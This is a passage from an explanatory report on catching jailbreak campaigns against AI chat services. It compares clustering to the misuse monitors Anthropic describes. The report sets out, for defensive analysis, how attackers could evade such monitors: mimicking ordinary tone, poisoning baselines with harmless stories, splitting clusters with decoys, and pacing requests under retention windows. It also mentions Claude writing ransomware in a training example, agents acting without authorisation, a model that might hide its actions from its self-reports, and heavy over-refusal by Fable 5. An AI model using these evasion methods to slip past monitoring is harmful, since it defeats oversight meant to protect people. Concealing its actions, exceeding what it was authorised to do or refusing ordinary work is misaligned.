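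Even the research version may leak private facts. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats mixed with real public conversations. The attacker could add conversations to the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack extracted the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost never wrong. It succeeded less often on larger datasets.

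Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was collecting conversations or what researchers wanted to learn from them. It also gave the clusters from its 2026 research programme to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks to identify users and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit left out outside researchers and their acquaintances, who might know a study's details and plant conversations in it. The two results don't conflict, because the audit found that the published clusters didn't reveal anyone's identity, while *CLIOPATRA* measured what an attacker could learn by tampering with the data first.

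The attacker needs to see the cluster descriptions, so the attack is mainly a risk when a company publishes them. Safety runs are less exposed because only a few staff see the results.

Large businesses can sometimes avoid having strangers read their conversations, but a novelist with a $20 subscription doesn't have the bargaining power to do so. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that many firms handle legal or medical material that only certain people may see, and that they objected to who the reviewers were. Anthropic designed a system for these customers that keeps the logs in the customer's cloud, where Anthropic's employees don't review them.

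## How can attackers adapt to a clustering detector?

An attacker who knows that a company clusters expressed values can make the attack look normal (mimicry), shift what the company treats as normal (baseline poisoning), or disrupt the clusters themselves. Researchers have demonstrated all three against other kinds of detector, mostly in laboratory tests where the attacker knew a lot about the target. Mimicry is probably the easiest to use against value labels, because a model can change its tone and still give the same harmful answer, though it is harder to hide that many requests are alike.

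### Mimicking a normal program

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) describes an attempt to evade pH, a descendant of Forrest and colleagues' system-call detector. pH stores sequences of six system calls. When a program makes a sequence that isn't stored, pH alerts the administrator and slows the program down.

Wagner and Soto defined one set containing every series of system calls that the detector accepts, and another containing every series that achieves the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible if any series is in both sets. Attackers can enlarge the second set by adding calls that do nothing, such as trying to open a file that doesn't exist. The detector pH records the call but not that it failed.

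The attacker has to know how the detector works and roughly which sequences it has stored. Wagner and Soto thought both were easy to learn, because the same software behaves similarly on any machine. The attacker also needs a way to take over the program without making unusual calls.

They started with an existing 15-call attack on a file-transfer server. Their search program found no version that pH would accept, because three of the calls never occurred in the server's normal behaviour. So they dropped those calls and changed the attack's goal from giving the intruder a command line to adding an administrator account to the password file. The program then found an acceptable series of about 135 calls, only eight of which carried out the attack. With the software already written, the search took a few hours.

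Wagner and Soto confirmed that a stricter detector accepted the disguised attack's series of calls, but they never ran the attack against a protected machine. They tried just one attack on one program, so the result shows that mimicry is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work.

The disguise also limited the attacker, who had to give up the command line and settle for a fixed action. How much a jailbreaker would have to give up depends on what they want from the model.

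### Blending into network traffic

The detector PAYL profiles how often each byte value appears in normal network packets. Attackers had tools that rewrote an attack every time they sent it, which defeats signature detection, but PAYL caught the rewritten attacks because they still didn't look like normal traffic. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues then evaded PAYL in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006).

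Fogla and colleagues replaced the bytes of the attack with bytes common in normal traffic, added code to reverse the replacement, and filled the remaining space with padding. They assumed the attacker knew how PAYL worked and controlled a machine that normally communicates with the target. PAYL had trained on 14 days of traffic, about 4.4 million packets, but the attacker needed only 8 to 40 packets of the right length to approximate its profile well enough.

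Making PAYL more sensitive did little to stop the attack. The attack needed two packets of 730 bytes to get through when PAYL flagged 0.01% of normal packets, and five when it flagged 10%. The defender would therefore have to accept a thousand times as many false alarms to make the attacker send three more packets. A version of PAYL that counted pairs of bytes was only slightly better, because it needed a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

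PAYL is easy to fool because byte counts reveal little about what a packet does. Value labels have the same weakness, since they reduce a whole conversation to about four short phrases.

### What would a change of tone cost?

For value labels, Wagner and Soto's two sets are the conversations with ordinary labels and the conversations in which the attacker gets what they want. These sets overlap even when nobody tries to evade the detector, because many technical jailbreaks leave no signal in the value labels. To evade the detector, someone using a persona jailbreak would have to change how the persona talks. This would take little research, because Huang and colleagues published their labelling prompt and the values that Claude expresses most often.

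The cost depends on whether the attitude is part of what the attacker wants:

| What the attacker wants | What they lose if the reply sounds ordinary |
|---|---|
| Exploit code | Nothing |
| A dossier on a victim | Nothing |
| Political propaganda | Little, since a reasonable tone may persuade better |
| Threats or hateful speeches | Most of what they wanted |

Attackers can evade value labels more easily when the harm lies in the information a response gives than when it lies in the attitude the response expresses. Most of the help with hacking or weapons that companies worry about is harmful because of the information.

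Attackers who switch to a polite persona might fail more often, because a persona's contempt for rules could be part of what gets the model to comply. Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

Wagner and Soto suggested that detectors record more of what a program does, including the details of each call and whether it succeeded. A clustering detector could similarly label what a reply enables as well as how it sounds. The attacker would then have to disguise the content, which is harder because the content is what they want. But the company would be relying mostly on a safety classifier, not on expressed values.

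### Teaching a detector that attacks are normal

Normal behaviour changes, so a detector that never updates will raise more and more false alarms. But retraining it on what people send lets attackers influence what it learns.

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this problem using traffic from Abilene, a US research network. The detector they attacked finds the few main patterns in how traffic varies across the network's links, treats them as normal and flags traffic that doesn't fit. It retrains every week. An attacker who plans to flood one route adds irregular bursts of extra traffic to it during the week before. The detector learns that large swings on that route are normal and is then more likely to miss the flood.

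An earlier summary of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), gives results for an attacker who can see only the traffic entering at one site:

| Average extra traffic on the poisoned links | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 24% |

Attackers did better when they were patient and increased the poisoned traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, which could give them a 50% chance of evasion. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a "Boiling Frog" attack. In their 2009 paper, they tested it on simulated data because Abilene's real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector didn't work consistently even without an attacker.

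Rubinstein and colleagues also imagined an attacker who could see and add traffic everywhere, and who knew future traffic levels. By adding 10% extra traffic, this attacker raised the share of missed floods to 38%, and adding 30% raised it to over 90%. They considered such knowledge unrealistic and thought that someone would probably notice that much extra traffic.

Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, uses robust statistics, which a few extreme values can't change much. It replaces the usual measure of variation with one based on medians. In their tests on the Abilene data, this greatly reduced the effect of poisoning and barely changed accuracy when there was no attack.

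An invented example shows why medians help. Over nine weeks, the value label "dominance" appears 25, 27, 29, 30, 31, 32, 33, 35 and 37 times. An attacker then raises two of those counts, 27 and 32, to 90 by generating harmless stories about tyrants. The company sets its alarm either four standard deviations above the mean or four units of a median-based measure of variation above the median.

| Method | Alarm threshold before poisoning | After |
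|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 46 | 149 |
| Median-based | 43 | 57 |

With the first method, the attacker can now add more than 100 jailbreak conversations to an ordinary week without setting off the alarm, and with the second, about 25.

The weeks of 90 would themselves set off an alarm, but a reviewer would find only fiction and might reasonably leave those weeks in the baseline. Poisoning is therefore safer for a jailbreaker than for most network attackers, because the stories used as poison break no rules. Medians stop helping if the attacker can poison more than half of the weeks, and they are slow to adjust when tyrant stories really do become popular.

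### How far can an attacker move a centre?

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gives limits on poisoning for a simple detector. The detector averages recent data to find a centre and flags any new point outside a fixed radius. It treats points inside the radius as normal and includes them in the average. The attacker's best strategy is to keep adding points just inside the radius, on the side where the planned attack lies, so that the centre drifts towards the attack.

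If the detector starts with n points and keeps everything it ever accepts, i added points move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If it always keeps exactly n points and drops an old one for each new one, they can move it by i/n. With n set to 1,000, the attacker needs about this many points:

| Distance to move the centre | Detector keeps everything | Detector keeps 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
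| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,000 | 5,000 |

A long memory makes poisoning far more expensive, but it also prevents the detector from adjusting to real changes.

These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Honest data pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies 10 of every 100 new points, and the centre has already moved D radii. The 10 attack points each push it outward by 1/n of a radius, and the 90 honest points each pull it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when 10 = 90 × D, so the centre stops at about 0.11 radii. In general, if the attacker's share of the data is ν, the expected shift can never exceed:

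ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by at most 0.05 radii on average, and one who supplies 15% can move it by at most 0.18, no matter how long the attack continues.

Kloft and Laskov tested this with real web requests and 20 kinds of attack. They calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation, an attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2% failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

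Another proposed defence is to monitor the false-positive rate. As the centre moves, legitimate points on the far side fall outside the radius, so false alarms increase. The operator can stop updating the detector when the rate passes a limit, which was 0.5% in the tests of this defence. An AI company could do the same, but it would need reviewers to identify the false alarms.

A limit on the attacker's share sounds reassuring for a service with millions of users, but what matters is the share of the data behind each particular baseline. This is how many conversations an attacker would need to make up 15% of some baselines of different sizes:

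| Baseline | Honest cases | Attacker's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| "Dominance" alone | 31 a week | 6 a week |
| An average top-level group of values | 47,000 a week | 8,300 a week |
| All traffic of a large chatbot | 10 million a day | 1.8 million a day |

If the company labels only one conversation in 100, the attacker must send 100 times as many. Even so, narrow baselines take far fewer conversations to poison than broad ones, although they are also the most likely to reveal a small campaign. The formula also assumes that the average of honest traffic stays the same, but a chatbot's average shifts when a new model or a popular game arrives.

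One remedy is for the company to limit each account's influence by counting it only once and leaving new accounts out of its baselines. Six conversations from one account would then count as one, so an attacker would need several established accounts to have the same effect. This follows from Kloft and Laskov's result, but they didn't test it.

### Joining and splitting clusters

An attacker can also add data that changes which points are grouped together. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Ariu and colleagues, 2013) tests this on single-linkage clustering, which starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. A single point placed between two clusters can therefore join them. To separate them again, the algorithm has to divide the data more finely, which splits other clusters.

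| Data | Points added | Clusters before | Clusters after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | 5% | About 9 | 20–25 |
| Images of handwritten digits | 0.2% | 3 | 100, the most that the test allowed |

In a set of about 1,000 images, 0.2% is only two images. Splitting a jailbreak campaign's cluster or merging it with a harmless one could hide the campaign. If the cluster splits, it may look like several small, unrelated groups. If it merges with a harmless cluster, the harmless conversations may determine the description that an analyst reads.

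Biggio and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the data, the algorithm and its settings. Adding points at random had no effect on the existing clusters in either of the two datasets, because the algorithm put each added point in its own cluster.

Attackers can use mimicry to hide points in a cluster. In one experiment, researchers gradually altered 100 images of the digit 3 until a clustering algorithm put them with the 6s. The altered images still looked much like 3s.

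Biggio and colleagues didn't test k-means. They expected it to resist poisoning better because it uses averages, but not necessarily to resist hiding. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) proves that k-means is vulnerable to a related attack, in which changing one point makes other points switch clusters.

Decoys could also exploit the way k-means neglects small groups. In the earlier example with labels along a line, there were fifty ordinary labels at 0, fifty at 4 and two sinister ones at 10. With k set to three, the sinister labels had a group of their own. Now suppose that an attacker gets two bizarre but harmless labels into the data, at 30:

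| Grouping with k set to three | Total squared distance to centres |
|---|---|
| 0 / 4 and 10 / 30 | 69 |
| 0 / 4 / 10 and 30 | 400 |
| 0 and 4 / 10 / 30 | 400 |

k-means favours the first grouping, so the decoys take the third group and the sinister labels go back among the ordinary ones.

Decoys might be easy to create in the original value study's design, because a label from a handful of odd conversations counts as much as "helpfulness". But an attacker who wants a label in a particular place has to get one model to express a strange value and another to describe it in the right words. Biggio and colleagues similarly note that a real sample with the desired numbers may be hard to construct.

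The company could use more groups or cluster the data several times with different settings. A watch list of bad values would avoid the problem, because decoys don't change the count for "amorality". The company could also estimate its exposure in advance. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many poisoned samples an attacker would need against three common anomaly detectors (k-means isn't one of them) and checks the estimates on standard test data.

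### Reusing a jailbreak or hiding it

Attackers can change the tone of the replies, but this doesn't hide that the requests are alike. A working jailbreak is valuable because people can reuse it, yet every use adds another conversation to the same cluster. The attacker can write new versions, each of which has to differ enough to escape the cluster and still get past the model's safeguards.

Suppose a new working version costs $100 of a skilled person's time, and the company blocks each version once it has noticed enough similar conversations. The cost per answer depends on how quickly the company notices:

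| Answers before a version is blocked | Cost per answer |
|---|---|
| 50 | $2.00 |
| 500 | $0.20 |
| 5,000 | $0.02 |

Kriminal's cheapest paid plan costs about 6.5 cents a message. At that price, a version would have to last about 1,540 answers to pay for itself, before any other costs. Clustering could therefore ruin such a business without catching every conversation. It would do little to stop someone who needs five answers about a weapon and never uses the jailbreak again.

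The $100 figure is a guess, and attackers may spend less if language models write new versions automatically. Simple rewording may not evade detection, though, because clustering by meaning can still group requests that are worded differently. This happened to the people who attacked Brown and colleagues' monitoring system.

Spreading requests over many accounts keeps each account's request count low, but the conversations still land in the same content cluster. It also costs money and leaves traces such as shared payment methods. Limits on new accounts raise that cost, but a rich attacker may be able to pay it, as Alibaba's second pool of accounts suggests.

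### Keeping a history across requests

An attacker can divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, or try many versions of a jailbreak until one works. Both are easier if the company judges each request separately and keeps no record of it. A defence can instead store past requests and compare new ones with them, preferably across accounts.

Brown and colleagues' system caught more of the simulated hacking campaigns than a monitor that checked one conversation at a time, though its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

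How long the company keeps records of suspicious requests also matters, because an attacker can slow down. If a system reacts to 20 related suspicious requests and discards each one after a set time, an attacker who knows this can send 19 and wait. Sending 10,000 requests this way would take about a year and a half if the system keeps each request for a day, and about ten years if it keeps each one for a week. Someone who needed only 19 requests wouldn't have to wait at all, but either delay would be unworkable for a reseller with paying customers, unless it had many unrelated jailbreaks to use in parallel.

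A longer memory also collects more false alarms about the same innocent people, such as the crime novelist in the earlier example.

### Can the company keep its method secret?

Wagner and Soto, Fogla and colleagues, and Kloft and Laskov all assumed that attackers would find out how a detector works. This assumption is standard in security because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone leaks how it works.

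A company can publish its general method and keep some details secret. Fogla and colleagues suggested that a network intrusion detector could count pairs of bytes separated by a randomly chosen gap. An attacker who didn't know the gap wouldn't know which pairs to imitate. Their early results suggested that such a detector could still model normal traffic well, but they left a full analysis for later. An AI company could keep its watch list private and change some of the questions it asks about each conversation. This wouldn't help much if a generally pleasant and responsible tone were enough to pass every version of the questions.

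Attackers may also succeed without knowing the clustering algorithm or its settings. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) describes an attack that needs neither. It makes small changes to the data and improves them over many generations. This requires feedback, and an AI company doesn't show outsiders its clusters, so the attacker would mostly have to learn from which accounts the company bans. The company would reveal less by banning a whole group at once than by banning accounts one by one, but some abuse would continue while it waited.

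### Why requiring two signals can help the attacker

Fogla and colleagues also recommended combining several models that use independent features, so that an attacker has to fool all or most of them. BotMiner's two views worked in a similar way. But if the company acts only when both signals agree, an attacker needs to defeat only one of them.

Take the earlier example with 10,000 harmless accounts, a check for undesirable values and a check for shared prompts. Suppose the attackers change their persona's tone, so that the value check flags only 2% of their accounts instead of 60%, the same as for harmless ones. If the two checks still err independently, the results are:

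| Rule | Harmless accounts flagged | Campaign flagged before | Campaign flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 2 | 48% | 1.6% |
| Shared prompts alone | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Either check | 298 | 92% | 80% |

Flagging only accounts that both the shared-prompt and value-label checks pick out works best until the attackers adapt, and then it misses almost the whole campaign. Flagging accounts that either check picks out is much harder to evade but produces about 150 times as many false alarms. If the company flags accounts for shared prompts and uses value labels only to order the reviews, attackers who change their tone can lower their accounts' priority, but the accounts stay in the review queue.

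## How do AI companies monitor for jailbreaks now, and where would clustering fit?

Anthropic checks conversations with Claude at several points. Classifiers can stop a reply while Claude is writing it, Claude assesses the exchange after the reply is finished, and slower systems check for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic describes these systems as checking for harmful requests, not expressed values. Clustering would fit among the slower systems, where it could help people find a jailbreak that the classifiers don't yet detect.

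### Classifiers that block in real time

The first version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model used the list to write example requests and replies, and the researchers trained two classifiers on these examples. One read the user's input, and the other checked the output as the model wrote it. If a new threat appeared, Anthropic could edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

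The prototype resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38%. In a public challenge, people tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got the model to answer all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average.

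A classifier that reads only the output can be tricked. If a user and the model first agree that "flour" will stand for a dangerous chemical, the reply might look like a bread recipe. In the 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues had the classifier read each reply together with the conversation that led to it. The system works in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first stage, which uses little compute, can tolerate more false positives because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

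This system uses a fortieth as much compute as a single classifier that reads every conversation in full, and it refused 0.05% of queries in real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody got the protected model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

Cybersecurity is harder to police than weapons, because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. Anthropic sorts these requests into four categories for Claude Fable 5:

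| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

Anthropic blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation in place of Fable 5.

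The margin was very wide at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls from 93.18% to 55.56% if refusals count as failures. Few ordinary users ask questions like these, so the classifiers may still interrupt only a small share of real conversations, but a biologist who asks them would be interrupted much more often than the average user.

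In return, Anthropic judged that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Monitoring also fails when a classifier is switched off. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A false-negative rate measured on traffic the classifiers screened would not reveal such a gap.

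### Fixing a newly found jailbreak

Classifiers trained on invented examples will miss some real jailbreaks, so Anthropic also prepared a way to repair the classifiers quickly. It pays people who report universal jailbreaks, up to $26,000 each in 2025, and hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets for others. A language model then writes many variations of each new jailbreak, and Anthropic retrains the classifier on them.

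Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from past red-teaming, which it split in half by date. Training on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days.

Splitting the attacks by date makes the test more realistic, because the later ones were not in the classifier's training data. But all the attacks came from the same red-teaming exercise, so many of the later attackers may have used tricks similar to the earlier ones. Anthropic expects some future attacks to get around this defence completely.

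The repair also raised the false-positive rate on one set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. In 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

In its 2025 plan, Anthropic assumed that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It expected a strong, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which would give such a person too little time. Like clustering, the plan offers less protection against someone who needs only a few answers.

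### Summarising an account's activity

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization to find abuse spread across many requests from one account. Suppose an account requests 400 hotel reviews, each of which looks like ordinary writing. A model first summarises each interaction, perhaps as "wrote a positive hotel review". A model then reads the summaries together and might report that the account requested 400 reviews of the same hotel, each written as a different guest.

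This method needs a description of what the company forbids, but no labelled examples of attacks. Anthropic uses it to monitor computer use and possible cyberattacks.

Summaries by account would fail if the 400 reviews came from 400 accounts, because each summary would mention only one review. Clustering could be used to find that the summaries were alike.

Anthropic's investigators also look for spikes in an account's activity and compare their data with outside reports about attackers. These checks resemble the older techniques of anomaly and signature detection, and a company can use them without judging the tone of any reply.

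### Claude assesses its own conversations

In October 2026 Anthropic described a newer layer, which it calls self-assessment. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain that after each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then records:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
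- what kind of harm
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation

Two articles on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) give more detail. Both are hostile in tone, but they agree on the main numbers. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作* (2026) reports that users can't see the assessment and that it doesn't become part of the conversation Claude reads later. The assessment averages about ten tokens, or fragments of words, and adds less than 2% to the computation. It needs so little because Claude has just processed the conversation and still has the results in memory, whereas a separate model would have to read everything again.

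Ten tokens is too short for a full explanation, so most assessments of harmless conversations are probably just a few fields.

Anthropic trained Claude to do this on example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was given the company's rules. *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (凤凰网 [ifeng], 2026) reports that the examples included conversations where Claude had complied with a harmful request. The training rewarded only the assessment, so Claude could learn to report such conversations without learning to comply. In one example, Claude wrote ransomware for a user who claimed to be running a security exercise, then gave the conversation the highest priority, 10, and recorded that it hadn't refused.

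### How accurate is self-assessment?

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

These figures measure how often self-assessment agrees with a stronger classifier. If both miss a polite jailbreak, it counts as a harmless conversation that self-assessment handled correctly. If only the stronger classifier misses a violation, self-assessment's correct flag counts as a false positive. The two probably share some mistakes, since Claude learned the task from a stronger model with similar instructions. To measure the true detection rate, Anthropic would need jailbreaks that it had found some other way.

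Larger models catch far more violations. ifeng reports that when Anthropic compared four sizes of model at the same 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations, the middle two 44% and 53%, and the largest 96%. A company that serves most of its users with a small, cheap model therefore couldn't rely on that model to assess itself.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could recognise kinds of harm that were missing from its training examples. It removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, and ifeng reports that detection barely fell, staying at 80% to more than 90% for fraud. This is an advantage over a classifier with a fixed list of topics. But Claude already knew what fraud was from the rest of its training, so the test doesn't show how well it would recognise a harm that nobody had written about.

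On a large service, a 1% false-positive rate would still produce far more false flags than people could read. The priority score helps, and so does knowing which customer each flag belongs to.

### Can a jailbroken model judge itself?

O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a separate moderation model, even a weak one, hasn't been exposed to the persona or argument that persuaded the main model to cooperate. With self-assessment, the model that was just persuaded by the jailbreak has to recognise it.

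In an Anthropic experiment, attackers tried to get Claude to do 24 tasks. Without blocking, they succeeded on 19 (79%). When the system used self-assessment to block harmful exchanges immediately, they still succeeded on 13 (54%). According to both ifeng articles, this is because attackers can see from a block which request set off the alarm, then reword it and try again.

When the system only recorded its assessments, it flagged 21 of 24 runs. If those were the same runs as in the test without blocking, it must have flagged at least 16 of the 19 successful attacks, because it missed only three runs. In that case, a prompt that gets Claude to comply usually doesn't stop Claude from reporting it afterwards. The 13 attacks that succeeded with blocking show that attackers can often find a prompt that does both if they can see when they are caught.

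The experiment is small, but it supports Anthropic's decision to use self-assessment for later review and suggests that self-assessment shouldn't be the only safeguard. O'Shei expects businesses to pair it with fixed controls that the model can't override.

A model that deliberately deceives its developers would be a different problem, because it could do something harmful and then report that nothing had happened. Self-assessment has already flagged a few cases in which Claude, acting as an agent, did things the user hadn't authorised, but those cases don't show what a model would report if it were trying to hide its actions.

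### Did grouping reveal the hidden misuse?

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. One API customer had more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026 the system also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams.

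Every night the system groups the day's flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags go to the safety team. One ifeng article calls this clustering and the other describes it as making lists. The method is much simpler than k-means and groups flags by who sent the requests, not by how similar the conversations are.

Counting flags is enough to detect a customer with 100,000 violations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a harmless customer would need about 10 million conversations to get that many flags by chance.

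More than half of the offending organisations had set off no other alarm in the previous month, according to ifeng. This suggests that self-assessment finds offenders that other alarms miss, but the strength of that evidence also depends on how many of the organisations reviewers confirmed as offenders, because an innocent organisation flagged a few times by chance would usually have set off no other alarms either.

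Here is an invented day's traffic that shows what a list by organisation can miss:

| Source | Conversations | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| A large company's help desk | 50,000 | 500 |
| A criminal reseller with one API key | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Each of 1,500 accounts in a jailbreak campaign | 1 | 1 |

The reseller is at the top of the list. The campaign has as many flags in total, but only one per account, the same as tens of thousands of innocent users. Clustering the flagged conversations by content could group the campaign's 1,500 together.

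### Monitoring conversations that stay with the customer

Some businesses have agreements that stop Anthropic from keeping their conversations. Anthropic used to check each of their requests only on its own, so it could miss misuse spread across several requests. In November 2026 it opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for patterns across requests while the customer stores the data in its own cloud.

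Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that automated systems analyse the stored conversations and, when they find a possible threat, create a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team can fetch the case from its storage or feed it into the software the team uses for other security alarms. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, adds that the team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

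This works well when a customer's own employee or AI agent has done something wrong, because the customer's security team knows who was supposed to be doing what. It works less well when the customer is the offender, because the people reviewing the alarms work for the customer.

Separate storage may also make some campaigns harder to find. If attackers use API keys stolen from ten companies, each company's security team can read only its own part of the traffic. An automated system would have to compare conversations across companies to find the whole campaign, but descriptions of the beta mention only patterns across one customer's requests. Launch coverage gives no detection or false-positive rates.

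### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations and may ban a user's other accounts, according to its 2026 post on community safety. Google operates part of Anthropic's new system. When customers use Claude through Google's managed service, Google runs the safeguards and the data stay in Google's cloud. Amazon does the same for its Bedrock service.

A test by the data company Scale AI suggests that AI companies' defences differ widely. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports the results for 1,849 prompts that asked models for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, produced a violation 44% of the time. Every closed model from a leading company stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. The test measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show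 which company would have noticed the attacker afterwards.

### The layers compared

| Layer | What it examines | How fast it acts | What it learns from | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Each exchange in context | During the reply | Synthetic examples | 0.05% of real queries refused |
| Rapid response | The same, after retraining | Hours to days | Examples of the new jailbreak | Attack success cut from 11% to 0.53% |
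| Self-assessment | The conversation after each reply | Flags at once, nightly lists for review | A stronger model's assessments | 78% agreement at 1% false positives |
| Hierarchical summaries | All of an account's activity | After the activity | Written rules | None in Anthropic's 2025 description |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Patterns across a customer's requests | After the requests | Not disclosed at launch | None at launch |

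The results aren't directly comparable, because they cover different harms and use different yardsticks.

Clustering can start without the rules or examples that each of these layers uses to identify harm. It can also connect similar conversations from unrelated accounts, which summaries by account and lists by organisation can't do.

### What should a company cluster?

A company could group conversations by features besides the values the model expresses. Of the five invented conversations below, the first three belong to one campaign, whose members all paste in the same persona prompt.

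| Conversation | Prompt structure | Task | Expressed value | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Campaign: exploit code | Shared persona | Programming | "Thoroughness" | Hacking |
| 2. Campaign: a victim's address | Shared persona | Research | "Thoroughness" | Surveillance |
| 3. Campaign: a threatening letter | Shared persona | Writing | "Dominance" | Harassment |
| 4. An unconnected hacker | Different | Programming | "Thoroughness" | Hacking |
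| 5. A novelist's villain | Different | Writing | "Dominance" | No harm |

Clustering by value puts conversations 1, 2 and 4 together, along with a huge amount of ordinary work, and groups the threatening letter with the novel. Clustering by task groups 1 with 4 and 3 with 5. Clustering by self-assessment separates the novelist from the attackers, but it also splits the campaign by kind of harm. Only clustering by prompt structure puts the campaign's three conversations in their own group.

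Most groups of conversations that share a prompt structure will come from ordinary products, because harmless businesses reuse prompts too. Every conversation with an airline's help desk, for example, starts with the same system prompt.

A company could get around this by clustering prompt structures only among conversations that self-assessment has flagged. Suppose a campaign makes up 500 of a day's 10 million conversations, or 0.005%. If self-assessment flags 78% of them and 1% of all other conversations, the campaign makes up about 0.39% of the flagged conversations. That is about 78 times its original share, so k-means is much less likely to absorb it into a larger cluster. The clustering would also take far less computing power.

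But a jailbreak that self-assessment misses would never reach the clustering step. The 78% figure comes from ordinary traffic and could be much lower for a clever new attack. The company should also cluster some unflagged conversations, chosen at random or from accounts with other suspicious signs.

In self-assessment notes, the model isn't limited to a fixed list, which is also the best feature of the original value labels. ifeng reports that about a third of the flags were for things that Anthropic's existing rules didn't cover. A cluster of similar explanations among those flags could reveal a new kind of abuse before anyone had written a rule about it. The notes also record whether Claude refused, so Anthropic can separate failed attempts from successful ones, which is difficult with value labels.

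Adding expressed values to the self-assessment would probably take little extra computation, because Claude has already processed the conversation and would need only a few more words to record that a reply was domineering or amoral. This would be most useful for threats, hateful speeches and other cases where the harm comes from the attitude. For exploit code, a reviewer learns much more from the field for the kind of harm than from "thoroughness".

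### Which jailbreaks matter most?

A company that finds several suspicious clusters has to decide which to deal with first. Anthropic has published a draft scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the scale's publication to early July 2026.

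Anthropic adds up scores on four axes to get the initial level:

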